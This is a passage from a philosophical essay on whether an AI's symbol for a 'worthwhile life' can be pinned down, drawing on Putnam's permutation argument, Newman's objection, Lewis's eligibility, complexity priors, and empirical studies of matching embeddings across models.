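This is strange because Georg Cantor proved that nobody can number the real numbers in this way. Set theory contains his proof, yet set theory has a countable model if it is consistent. These results are compatible because, inside the model, the sentence "the real numbers are uncountable" means only that the model contains no numbering of them, although a numbering exists outside the model.

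A swap rearranges the same things, but the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem shows that the sentences may not even determine how many things there are. Putnam used the theorem in a more ambitious argument. He considered an ideal scientific theory that is consistent, passes every possible test and implies that the world is infinite. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent first-order theory has a model, and the upward theorem implies that this one has a model with exactly as many things as the world. If we match the things in that model one to one with the things in the world, and let each predicate apply to the counterparts of the things it applied to in the model, the theory is true of the world. The construction still works when words such as "red" and "touches" must apply correctly to everything that humans can observe, as Putnam also required. He concluded that someone who thinks the ideal theory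 might be false must explain what makes this interpretation wrong.

The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem matters less to the question about W than its fame suggests. Only finitely many people have ever lived, and a first-order sentence can fix the number of people at, for example, exactly four. If W can take any value between 0 and 1, the theorem does affect what "any value" covers, but it's hard to see how a mistake about that would harm anyone. Changing the logic would not stop the swap either. Second-order logic, which also has variables for properties, can escape the theorem on its standard reading, but two interpretations that differ only by a swap still make the same second-order sentences true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks that the big theorems add only minor points to Putnam's argument. The crucial step is the nearly trivial point that sentences true of one arrangement of things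 are also true of any exact copy of it.

### Four people or four spoons

The mathematician Max Newman made much the same point half a century earlier. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of whatever lies beyond our perceptions. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman explains structure with a map of acquaintances. The map has a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. It has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like knowing somebody.

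Newman objected that we know almost nothing about the world if we know only that *some* relation gives it a certain structure. Any collection with the right number of members has such a relation. We can define one by drawing the structure as a map of dots and lines, matching each thing in the collection with its own dot, and counting two things as related when a line joins their dots.

The four sentences about W are just as easy to satisfy. They are true of Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora, and also of four spoons in a drawer, if a, b, c and d name the spoons and W applies to any two of them in the right order. A richer network with words for love, grief and sleep would also be true of enough spoons, if every word in it may stand for anything.

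The method of Ramsey and Lewis, which replaces W with a variable and says that something fits, avoids this result only if the other words keep their meanings. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, consider a consistent theory in which only the observational words keep their meanings and all the theoretical words become variables. Something must then fit if the theory's observational consequences are true and the world has the right number of things. So if an AI's theory of worthwhile lives predicted every smile and every survey answer, something would fit W however people's lives were really going.

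Requiring W to stand for a real property, and not for an arbitrary list of people, may not be enough, because a real property can match a list that looks arbitrary. Newman gave a similar example for relations. He took four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the others and holds between no other pairs. It looks like a mere list of pairs, but "named by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links exactly those pairs. To exclude such relations, one would have to say that some relations are *important* and others trivial, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

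Russell conceded the objection in a letter that Demopoulos and Friedman reprint, writing that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He added that he had never really meant that we know only structure, because he had always assumed that some relations we perceive also connect things we don't perceive. Carnap had met the same difficulty and proposed to admit only "natural" relations, ones that people could experience. He wanted to count this restriction as part of logic, which Demopoulos and Friedman, like Newman, find absurd. They seem right that it isn't part of logic, but it might still be a good restriction, and Lewis later defended a very similar one.

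### Right, wrong and their neighbours

Moral words might seem especially exposed to swaps, because people so often explain them through one another. Jackson and Pettit divide folk morality into three sorts of clause. Input clauses lead from non-moral facts to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal clauses connect moral words with each other, as in "the best option is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour, as in "people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians". Write T for all the clauses together and replace the moral words with variables x₁ to xₙ, where xᵢ takes the place of "rightness". Jackson and Pettit's definition is then:

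y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

The philosopher Michael Smith raised what he called the permutation problem for definitions like this one, using colours as his model. If we replace every colour word in the platitudes about colours with a variable, the remaining pattern of similarities and differences may be so regular that red and some other colour fit the same place in it. Moral words might be interchangeable in the same way.

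Suppose, for example, that a morality has only two clauses: no act is both right and wrong, and every act is one or the other. The properties of being right and being wrong fit these clauses, but they also fit if we swap them, so that "right" stands for being wrong and "wrong" for being right. By the definition above, an act is then right if it has *either* property, and wrong if it has either. Every act is therefore both right and wrong, which the first clause rules out.

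In *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, Williamson (2001) challenges Jackson's modified Ramsey sentences, which assume that only one set of properties fits folk morality. If folk morality is loose enough that some set of properties is guaranteed to fit it, several sets may fit.

Jackson and Pettit can handle the miniature case by adding an input clause such as "inflicting suffering is typically wrong". The reversed properties no longer fit, because "suffering" was not replaced by a variable. Their network is connected to non-moral words at both ends, so the spoons example is not a problem for it. Williamson's worry still applies to properties that differ only in cases the clauses don't cover, such as the near-copy of W that excludes people whose memories a machine has rewritten.

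An AI would be in the situation Jackson and Pettit describe if it had grounded symbols for suffering, sleep and friendship. Otherwise it would be in the situation Newman describes, however many platitudes it was given.

### "Just more theory"

It seems natural to reply that *a* refers to Ana because Ana is connected to it and Carl isn't. Perhaps a camera filmed Ana, and the AI built its file on *a* from the footage. Putnam discusses a theory of this kind, on which a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. If that theory is correct, *a* cannot refer to Carl.

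Putnam answers that adding a causal theory of reference to the AI's sentences is "just adding more theory". Suppose the AI stores the sentence "a is the source of this file". The interpreter reassigns "source" along with everything else, so that "source" links the file to Carl and the sentence stays true. Putnam thinks the causal theory would fix what the AI's words refer to only if something had already attached the word "causes" to one definite relation "with metaphysical glue".

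Lewis accepts the argument about sentences but not this retort. He thinks Putnam refuted *global descriptivism*, the view that all the words in a language get their reference together, from whatever interpretation makes the speakers' total theory true. But a causal constraint requires an interpretation to fit the actual causal relations, rather than to make some sentences about causation true. A camera that points at Ana points at her whether or not anyone has settled what "points at" means. Lewis admits that a sceptic can keep asking what the words in each answer mean, and so never lose the debate, but he replies that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another".

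Lewis has the stronger argument, but it does not support the idea that logic alone can fix the meaning of W. Storing the sentence "my symbols refer to whatever causes them" does not help an AI fix that meaning, though a camera might.

Putnam blamed the problem on the idea that people could know everything about how to use a language and still need to find an interpretation for it. He did not conclude that "cat" might mean dog. Someone who understands English can say that the swapped interpretation is wrong because we don't use "cat" for dogs. This is a sensible reply about one's own language, but an engineer can't learn from it which facts about a machine make up its "use" of W.

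These arguments imply that nothing settles whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, regards them as a problem only for accounts of meaning on which words mean whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to them. Armstrong's proposal to look for the only sensible way of grounding a database is such an account, so he needs some standard for the best interpretation beyond making the sentences true.

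A causal link also helps more with names than with W. The same footage connects the AI to Ana's smile, her income and her mood, and W could track any of these. Some philosophers also doubt that causal theories suit moral words. *On ethical naturalism and the philosophy of language* rejects a popular causal account of them and returns to the network approach.

### Properties that are easier to mean

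Lewis looked for a further constraint in the things that words might refer to. He thought that most classes of things are miscellaneous and that only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. A word is more likely to refer to one of those few, which he called more *eligible*. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things are more eligible than metal things, green things are less eligible than either, and all three are more eligible than the countless classes whose members have nothing in common. Lewis could still refer to the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe by listing its parts, but he thought it a poor candidate for what an ordinary word refers to.

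On this view, the correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with giving its words eligible referents. Sud calls this theory *reference magnetism*, and cites Wolfgang Schwarz's argument that Lewis never adopted it and only offered it to people who shared certain assumptions of Putnam's. The swapped reading of "grieves" does badly by this standard because it applies to people whose partners in an arbitrary pairing are grieving, and who may have nothing else in common.

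Putnam called talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover elite properties, such as mass and charge, so anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in them. Cats and pencils are less elite than mass, but we can define them from the elite properties in a long chain of steps. Defining an arbitrary jumble of things would take a far longer chain.

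Lewis's theory would make most swaps bad interpretations without requiring us to stipulate anything. It still leaves some indeterminacy. Lewis thought it was vague how truth should be weighed against eligibility, so several interpretations might tie for best, and he said a sensible realist would not demand more determinacy than that. It is also unclear whether *evaluative* properties such as W are eligible, since they have no obvious role in physics.

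### What a swap costs to describe

Armstrong's complexity prior works in a similar way and is easier to calculate with. Let K(I) be the length in bits of the shortest description of interpretation I, and give each interpretation an initial probability proportional to 2^(−K). If I is the ordinary interpretation and J the swapped one, the odds in favour of I are:

P(I) / P(J) = 2^(K(J) − K(I))

Both interpretations make every sentence true, so further sentences leave these odds exactly where they were. That is why the sentences could never break the tie. The prior can break it, because whoever describes J by starting from I must also describe the swap:

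K(J) ≈ K(I) + K(π)

Specifying one of the 24 arrangements of four people takes about 4.6 bits, which gives odds of about 24 to 1 against any particular arrangement. For eight billion people, a typical arrangement takes about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes, and the odds against it are about 2^(250 billion) to 1. Simple shuffles take far fewer bits. The rule "Pair people off by date of birth and swap the partners" fits on one line, but the ordinary interpretation doesn't need that extra line.

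The prior gives less protection when two interpretations mirror each other. In the example with four people, the swapped W applies to exactly those whose lives are going badly, and "is having a bad life" is no harder to describe than "is having a good life". Only the names and the words without opposites, such as "grieves", make the swapped interpretation longer to describe. If an AI's network consisted entirely of opposites, such as good and bad, seek and avoid, or help and harm, reversing them all might add only a bit or two to the description. Armstrong's hedonium program is an example, since it runs the same if "happiness" and "suffering" are swapped.

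The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, as Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" shows. A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. "Bleen" is the same with green and blue exchanged. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. Defining "grue" in English takes two colours and a time, so "green" seems simpler to English speakers. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would also need two colours and a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

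We can do the same with W. Let V apply to worthwhile lives until the end of 2050 and to lives on a pleasure drip from then on, and let V* apply to the same two kinds of life in the opposite order. V has a longer description than W in English, but a shorter one in a language where V and V* are basic words. A complexity prior written in that language would favour V.

There is a limit to how much a change of language can do. For any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that, for every x,

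|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

since a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other, and c need be no longer than the longer of the two translators. A language in which a typical shuffle of eight billion people counted as simple would differ from ordinary ones by something like those 31 gigabytes, and nobody would adopt it by accident. But V and the near-copy of W each add only a clause to W. A modest change of basic vocabulary could put either of them ahead. So the prior deals well with wild reinterpretations, whichever reasonable language one uses, and much less well with the close rivals that would worry a designer.

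Lewis's theory amounts to choosing a language whose basic words name the fundamental properties of physics, since his chains of definability are close to description lengths in that language. This excludes "grue" and V for a principled reason, but it gives W a very long description, because W has to be defined through brains, people and whole lives. The level of some chemical in the brain has a much shorter description. Where the sentences about W leave a case open, this standard may therefore favour pleasure or some other simple substitute. Under Lewis's trade-off, a true sentence about drugs can outweigh simplicity, but only if the designers have included one. Williams, whose thesis is about whether virtues such as simplicity can discredit rival interpretations, discusses six objections to Lewis's solution.

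### Who counts as "everyone"?

So far the interpreter has been free to reassign names and predicates but not *quantifiers*, words like "everyone" and "someone". Sud argues that this leaves a serious gap. Suppose some candidate meanings for predicates are more natural than others, and the best interpretation combines natural meanings with a good fit to how we use sentences. Sud proves that this is not enough to give the quantifiers a determinate meaning, given a weak assumption about the limits of what our language can express. Given a slightly stronger assumption, it isn't enough to give the predicates one either. Sud recommends supposing that meanings for logical words can also be more or less natural, as Ted Sider had already proposed on other grounds.

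A simpler example shows how a quantifier can be misinterpreted even when W is interpreted correctly. Suppose that besides Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora there are four people without names, each of whom matches one of the named four in every respect the language has a word for, including their relations to others. The language also has no way to count people or to say that two of them are different. Then "everyone" can range over all eight people or only the four with names, and every sentence keeps its truth value. W means the same natural thing either way, but on the narrower reading, an AI that set out to give everyone a worthwhile life would ignore the four without names.

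Sud's own construction allows far more candidates, and much stranger ones, than a choice of which people to include, because it treats the meaning of a quantifier as a function that takes the meaning of a predicate and returns the meaning of a whole sentence. In practice a designer could rule out versions of "everyone" that include only my neighbours by giving the AI a way to count and a register of births, but that would add a link to the world rather than another sentence.

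### An attempted proof about harm

An argument from information theory, published in January 2025, has a more sweeping conclusion, that no specification inside an AI system can completely capture harm. Since harm and W are closely related, the conclusion would apply to W as well. The argument compares true harm, O, which is defined outside the system, with R, the reward the system has learned. Its first claim is that even with unlimited demonstrations, the information R carries about O can't exceed the "semantic entropy" of human values, a measure of how unsettled their meaning is. Its second claim is that mismatches are inevitable because the mapping between O and R is not one to one.

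Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Write H(O) for the uncertainty about whether a case is harmful, and H(O | R) for what remains of it once we know what R gives for that case. Then:

information that R carries about O = H(O) − H(O | R)

The specification is complete if H(O | R) is zero. Suppose half of all cases are harmful, so H(O) is one bit. If R is wrong at random in one case out of ten, it carries about 0.53 bits of information about O. If R is always right, it carries the full bit, which the formula allows.

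It also doesn't matter that harm lies outside the system. A smoke detector could go off in all and only the cases where there is a fire, even though the fire is outside it. The limit from semantic entropy creates a gap only if that entropy is smaller than H(O), and showing that would require evidence about human values. The point about mappings is ambiguous, because R loses information only if one description covers both harmful and harmless cases, not if several descriptions correspond to the same harm. Many specifications do have this fault, but the claim that *every* specification must have it is the argument's conclusion, so it can't also be a premise. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from these premises, though it might still be true if human ideas of harm are unsettled enough.

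The measure also doesn't detect the problem that Putnam's swap reveals. Suppose R labels every harmful case "harmless" and every harmless case "harmful". R still carries the full bit of information about O, because anyone who knows the labels are reversed can work out the correct label in every case. By this measure, the specification is complete, even though a system that took the labels at face value would do harm whenever it tried to avoid it.

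## Has meaning been recovered from structure alone in practice?

Nobody has deciphered Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete. In his 2020 post *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in this script. We couldn't read it. But if we also had a short text in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone, we could work out the language and read the whole encyclopaedia, even though the short text itself contains very little information.

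Such a short key is enough only because the encyclopaedia's author knew about the world. Armstrong contrasts the encyclopaedia with a random text containing the same amount of information. A key could turn the random text into true sentences, but the key would have to contain essentially all the facts itself. This helps with Newman's objection about structure, because very few texts describe the world under a *short* key, even though any text can mean anything if we allow any key at all.

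Patterns in the encyclopaedia also give clues without any key. Suppose we suspect that "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that "snark" means "fur". If "gavagai" nearly always appears with "snark", it probably means "rabbit", and if it never does, it probably means "cooked meal". Armstrong thinks such clues make some interpretations more likely without making any of them certain. Perhaps enough clues could replace the bilingual text. Researchers have tested this idea on the internal representations of AI models.

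### Matching two maps without a key

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, a picture or a passage. We can treat the numbers as coordinates, so each item is a point, and similar items lie close together. The coordinates mean nothing by themselves. Ramidi and Scharp point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that if we train the same model twice on the same data, "cat" gets different numbers each time, because training starts from random values. But its position relative to "dog", "kitten" and everything else stays the same.

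For example, suppose that in one model, cat and dog are 2 apart, dog and lorry are 8 apart, and cat and lorry are 9 apart. A second model has three unlabelled points: q and r are 2 apart, r and p are 8 apart, and q and p are 9 apart. The only matching that preserves all three distances is q as cat, r as dog and p as lorry. We can find it without any examples of which point goes with which word. But if the distance of 8 were 9 in both models, we could swap cat and dog and the distances would still match.

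Distances in real models never agree exactly, so the aim is to find the matching π that makes the total mismatch as small as possible:

sum over all pairs i, j of (A(i, j) − B(π(i), π(j)))²

Here A(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in the first model, and B gives the distances in the second. Three items have 6 possible matchings, and ten items have 3,628,800. Nobody could check every matching for a hundred items, so researchers use shortcuts.

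### From words to whole passages

The first successes were in translating words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) traces how researchers first linked the word embeddings of two languages with a simple linear map, then found that a rotation was enough, and finally learned to fit the rotation without a dictionary. Alexis Conneau and colleagues took that last step in 2017 by adjusting the map until a second network could no longer distinguish the translated words from real words of the other language. In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola matched words across languages by comparing distances, as in the example above.

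These methods had an advantage that we might lack with Linear A, because almost every common word in one vocabulary had a counterpart in the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They took two models that turn English passages into embeddings and gave each a million passages, with no passage in common. They then trained a translator, vec2vec, to map embeddings from one model's space to the other's.

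Since the translator is trained without correct answers, its training relies on other requirements. A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. An embedding translated to the other space and back should end up roughly where it started. Embeddings that are close together should stay close together after translation. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers dropped either the round-trip requirement or the closeness requirement.

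To test the translator, they embedded new passages with both models, translated one model's embeddings, and checked whether each translated embedding was closest to the other model's embedding of the same passage. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 attempts, or once in 800 for the tweets.

| Test material | Correct nearest match, from worst to best pair of models |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia text, as in training | 82% to 100% |
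| Tweets | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 100% |
| Wikipedia text, to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0% to 72% |

Some of the perfect scores are less impressive than they look because three of the five text models share an underlying design, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without any translation. Between models of different designs, untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance, but vec2vec still found the right passage at least 82% of the time on material like its training data. Jha and colleagues also turned the translated embeddings of 50 company emails back into rough text, and for some pairs of models, up to 80% of the results revealed something about the original email.

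The method needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from the first model, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

So the short bilingual text isn't always necessary. Here, a second huge body of text about the same world, by the same kind of author, replaced it. The equivalent in Armstrong's story would be finding an English encyclopaedia with different articles. All of these models had learned from human writing, so we can't tell from the experiment whether we could decipher a mind that formed its concepts in some other way.

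### Matching pictures to words

Matching pictures to text is a harder test, because the vision model and the language model have learned from different kinds of data. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers used ten classes of object, such as cats and ships, in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025). For each class, they averaged the vision model's embeddings of many pictures, and averaged the language model's embeddings of several phrases naming the class. They then looked for the matching between picture averages and phrase averages that best preserved the distances between classes.

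With ten classes, random guessing gets 10% right. The best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80% on one set of pictures and 100% on another, each time with a different language model. Most of the other vision models also beat chance. In a further test, the researchers didn't tell the system which pictures belonged together, so it sorted them into ten clusters by similarity and matched the clusters to words. At best, this gave 51% of the pictures the right label.

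The results for more than ten classes need more caution. Schnaus and colleagues did the matching without the true pairing, but they had used that pairing to choose classes that the two models represented alike. Accuracy was high for some sets of fewer than 40 classes and fell as the sets grew. Learning may also not fully explain the agreement between vision and language. When the researchers shuffled the true pairing, the agreement fell steadily, and they report that this also happened with untrained networks. Some of the shared structure must therefore come from the pictures and sentences themselves.

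An interpretation can fit the structure much better than chance and still be wrong about most things, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to interpret an AI's symbols this way. On a ten-class problem, the best possible matching had a mismatch of 0.32 and got every class right. A standard shortcut found matchings with an average mismatch of 0.55, compared with 1.81 for random ones, but they got only 38% of the classes right.

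A few known pairs make the problem far easier. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of early word learning by Aho and colleagues, in which a system had to match two new words to two new pictures by comparing them with concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Armstrong's bilingual text might therefore be very short.

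### Do all models converge on one picture of the world?

Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed a general explanation for such results in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or anything else. If this is true, a capable AI might arrive at something like our concepts whatever we train it on, which would make blind matching much more promising for W.

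Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the average share of pictures in the first list whose captions appear in the second. Stronger language models had higher scores.

Several papers from 2026 dispute what this means. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected that 1,024 pictures were too few. If a collection has only a handful of cars, both models will pick the same cars as neighbours because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model may pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same make. They repeated the measurement with 15 million items. The score for one pairing of a vision model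 with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs of vision models or of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement between text and pictures stayed stable.

They conclude that vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

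Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the representations being compared are unrelated. This happens because larger networks have more dimensions, and also more layers, which gives more chances to find two layers that happen to agree. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairing many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart things are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes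 that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) defend the hypothesis in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Across 21 models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 for careful human-written captions, against 0.46 for the noisy Wikipedia ones. This is a good reply to the claim that the trend has stopped, but not to the point about detail, because they also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours. Even then, the best agreement between vision and language was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

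For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words, not including "elephant" or "dog", to fit a single rotation from a text-only language model to a model that answers questions about pictures. When they rotated the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" and added it to the second model's processing of a dog photo, its answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". Similar rotations worked on image classifiers that had not been trained on text. These results show that the models use their representations in similar ways, which a similarity score can't show. But fitting the rotation required words already matched between the models, so meaning was not recovered from structure alone.

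*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) argues that the remaining differences will not disappear as models grow, because they come from the data. In one example, a vision model gives a similarity of 0.96 to a picture of red buses in a British city and a picture of an old building at night, but their captions have a similarity of only 0.44. The paper also proves that a linear map can carry every concept exactly from one space to another only if every analogy in the first space, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", also holds in the second. On 15,455 analogies, every text model had the right answer among its ten best guesses more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45% of the time.

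This need not conflict with the elephant experiment, since an approximate rotation can work for many words even if no map works exactly for all of them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the support beyond ordinary vision and language models, reporting partial convergence among systems that learn to predict what happens next, though only in five simulated tasks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) had found that vision and language models share even subtle distinctions that match human judgements, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Koepke and colleagues measured. On present evidence, the hypothesis looks well supported for models of the same kind and for broad categories, but it is doubtful that text and picture models share fine distinctions, such as the one between a worthwhile life and a merely pleasant one.

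### What a good match leaves open

Putnam showed that we can reassign every name and predicate and still keep every sentence true. Blind matching works because it allows much less freedom. We can pair words with pictures however we like, but we can't change which pictures count as similar. A swap therefore goes unnoticed only if it preserves all the distances, and real data are too irregular for that to happen often.

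This shows how much can follow once a single relation has a fixed meaning, but it doesn't refute Putnam, who would let the interpreter reassign "similar" as well. The result is still encouraging for a designer, because a vision model's measure of similarity comes from pixels and training, not from anyone's interpretation of the word "similar".

A match between two models is only a match between two sets of symbols. If point 4,071 in one text model corresponds to "worthwhile" in another, we know what the point means because *we* already know what "worthwhile" means. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) uses the success of dictionary-free translation to argue that language models have at least "weak" reference, by which he means reference to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

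Philosophers raised doubts about this kind of evidence long before the recent experiments. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzon (1999) argued that an early technique for comparing the distances inside two neural networks still allows more than one translation between them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies a related objection, the disjunction problem, to the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose a state of a network occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights. The state may represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it may represent horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights and always be right. Comparing similarities in this network with those in a second one can't settle which, because the second may respond to the same mixture.

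The same difficulty applies to W. Two models trained on the same human writing might agree about every life in it even if both had learned the near-copy of W that excludes people with machine-rewritten memories. So agreement between models is weak evidence about cases that neither was trained on.

Evaluative words may also be harder to match than words for objects. Schnaus and colleagues think that blind matching is very unlikely to work for concepts like "freedom of speech", which appear in text but not in pictures. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts partly explain why vision models do so badly on analogies. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that the agreement between human and model representations of a word's meaning depends on the word's concreteness, roughly how far it names something we can perceive. "Worthwhile" is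 very abstract. The blind picture experiments matched classes of object, so they provide no direct evidence about evaluative words.

Matching text with text should be easier, since people often write about good and bad lives. But opposites are a problem, as they were for the complexity prior. If "a good life" and "a bad life" lay at the same distances from everything else, a matching could swap them. Real text is probably not that symmetrical, because people write differently about what they want and what they fear. Still, high overall accuracy wouldn't rule out a swap, since a translator could get 99% of words right and reverse the pair that matters most.

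### The plateau that Armstrong predicted

At the end of his 2020 post, Armstrong wrote that the symbols of the GPT models, OpenAI's series of text generators, were almost certainly ungrounded, and he therefore predicted that later models would level off at or near the best human ability. He argued that a system can write like a human by using a fairly simple model of how people write, without modelling the physics and biology that produce people. Training would lead to the deeper model only if that model did significantly better and each step towards it also brought an improvement. He thought the first condition might hold but the second was very unlikely to.

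Armstrong's prediction of a plateau was wrong about the successors of GPT-3. Søgaard wrote in 2025 that language models match or exceed humans at recognising what follows from a sentence and at reasoning by analogy. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

It is harder to say whether Armstrong's argument was wrong too, because the leading models no longer learn only from text. They also learn from pictures, from using tools such as programs that run code, and from reinforcement, in which a system gets a reward when its answer passes a check. Pictures and tools give a model kinds of contact with the world that GPT-3 lacked. Reinforcement is a weaker defence of his forecast, because he listed it among the pressures that might push a model towards deeper understanding and still expected a plateau.

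He also proposed a cleaner test, in which a GPT model is given every physics paper up to 1904 to see whether it can produce special and general relativity. He wrote that he would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did. An ordinary current model cannot take this test because its training text already contains many discussions of Einstein's work.

Superhuman results in mathematics also provide little evidence about W, since a computer can check a proof without any information about people. Mistakes about pictures may be more relevant. Gideoni and colleagues cite a study in which vision-language models miscounted the legs of a three-legged chicken because they relied more on general knowledge about chickens than on the picture. An AI that judged lives this way might misjudge a particular widow even if it had learned everything people have written about widows.

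## What does contact with the world add?

Two AI models can agree perfectly about which symbols go together and still both be wrong about the people they judge, so a designer needs a standard for when a symbol matches something in the world. Armstrong proposed one in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018). Let X be a variable inside an agent, such as a number in its memory, and let x be a variable in the world, such as the temperature of a room. By Armstrong's standard, X is a symbol for x over a set of environments if and only if knowing X lets one predict x well in those environments.

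We can make "predict well" exact with the measure from the argument about harm, the number of bits of information that one variable carries about another. It is also called *mutual information*:

I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

X is a good symbol for x when H(x | X), the uncertainty left about x once we know X, is near zero. A symbol with reversed labels still passes this test, as it did for harm.

The definition mentions a set of environments because of how arguments about machine understanding usually go. One person claims that a machine's variable stands for x and describes a situation in which the two match. A critic describes another in which they don't and concludes that the machine never understood x. Armstrong infers that people already judge understanding by errors, so he keeps track of which environments cause them.

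### Black cats and white dogs

Suppose we train a neural network to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures in which every cat is black and every dog is white. The network may learn to sort by colour alone. The table shows how much information its output would then carry about colour and about species in three sets of 100 pictures.

| Pictures | Information about "black" | Information about "cat" |
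|---|---|---|
| 50 black cats, 50 white dogs | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 40 black cats, 10 white cats, 10 black dogs, 40 white dogs | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 25 of each combination | 1 bit | 0 bits |

On the training pictures, the output is a perfect symbol for both "black" and "cat". Armstrong thinks it makes no sense to ask which of these it *really* means there, because the two words are synonyms in a world without white cats or black dogs. The question has an answer only once someone shows the network a white cat or a black dog.

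An AI's symbol for W could be in the same position. If everyone the AI had observed with a worthwhile life also had friends, the symbol would stand equally well for having friends until the AI observed someone with a worthwhile life and no friends.

### A thermostat, a person and a robot

Armstrong's main example comes from a dispute between the computer scientist John McCarthy and Searle about whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Armstrong thinks the real problem with the thermostat is that its internal variable matches the temperature only in a narrow range of situations. He compares the thermostat with a person trying hard to report the right temperature and an idealised superintelligent robot with the same aim.

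| Environments | Thermostat | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory | works | works | works |
| Ordinary life | fails in some cases | works | works |
| A rather stupid adversary interferes | fails | mostly works | works |
| A very intelligent adversary interferes | fails | fails | works |
| Every possible environment | fails | fails | fails in some cases |

Outside the laboratory, someone might leave the thermostat's thermometer in the sun. The person or the robot would move it into the shade, but the thermostat would keep giving too high a temperature. If someone replaced the wire from the thermometer with a different one, the thermostat's variable would no longer be related to the temperature but would still match the current in the new wire. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is better described as measuring current, although nothing in the laboratory could have distinguished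 the two descriptions.

The person eventually fails too, when the adversary's tricks become too hard to follow. But the person might recover if somebody explained the trick, whereas no information would make the thermostat behave correctly.

Armstrong also considers the human sensation of feeling hot, which predicts temperature badly almost everywhere because fever, anger or coming in from the snow can change it. Yet the idea of temperature came from this sensation. Physicists later replaced that idea with a narrower, rigorously defined one that fits the original feeling rather poorly.

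Armstrong later preferred the example of an alarm that should detect intruders, because people are poor at measuring temperature. In *Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019), he admits that a better agent may fail in some environments where a worse one succeeds. For instance, a guard might accept a bribe, which an alarm never would. He therefore weights environments with a complexity prior, updated on what we know about the actual world. He would bet that the better agents' variables match the intruder across a more probable set of environments.

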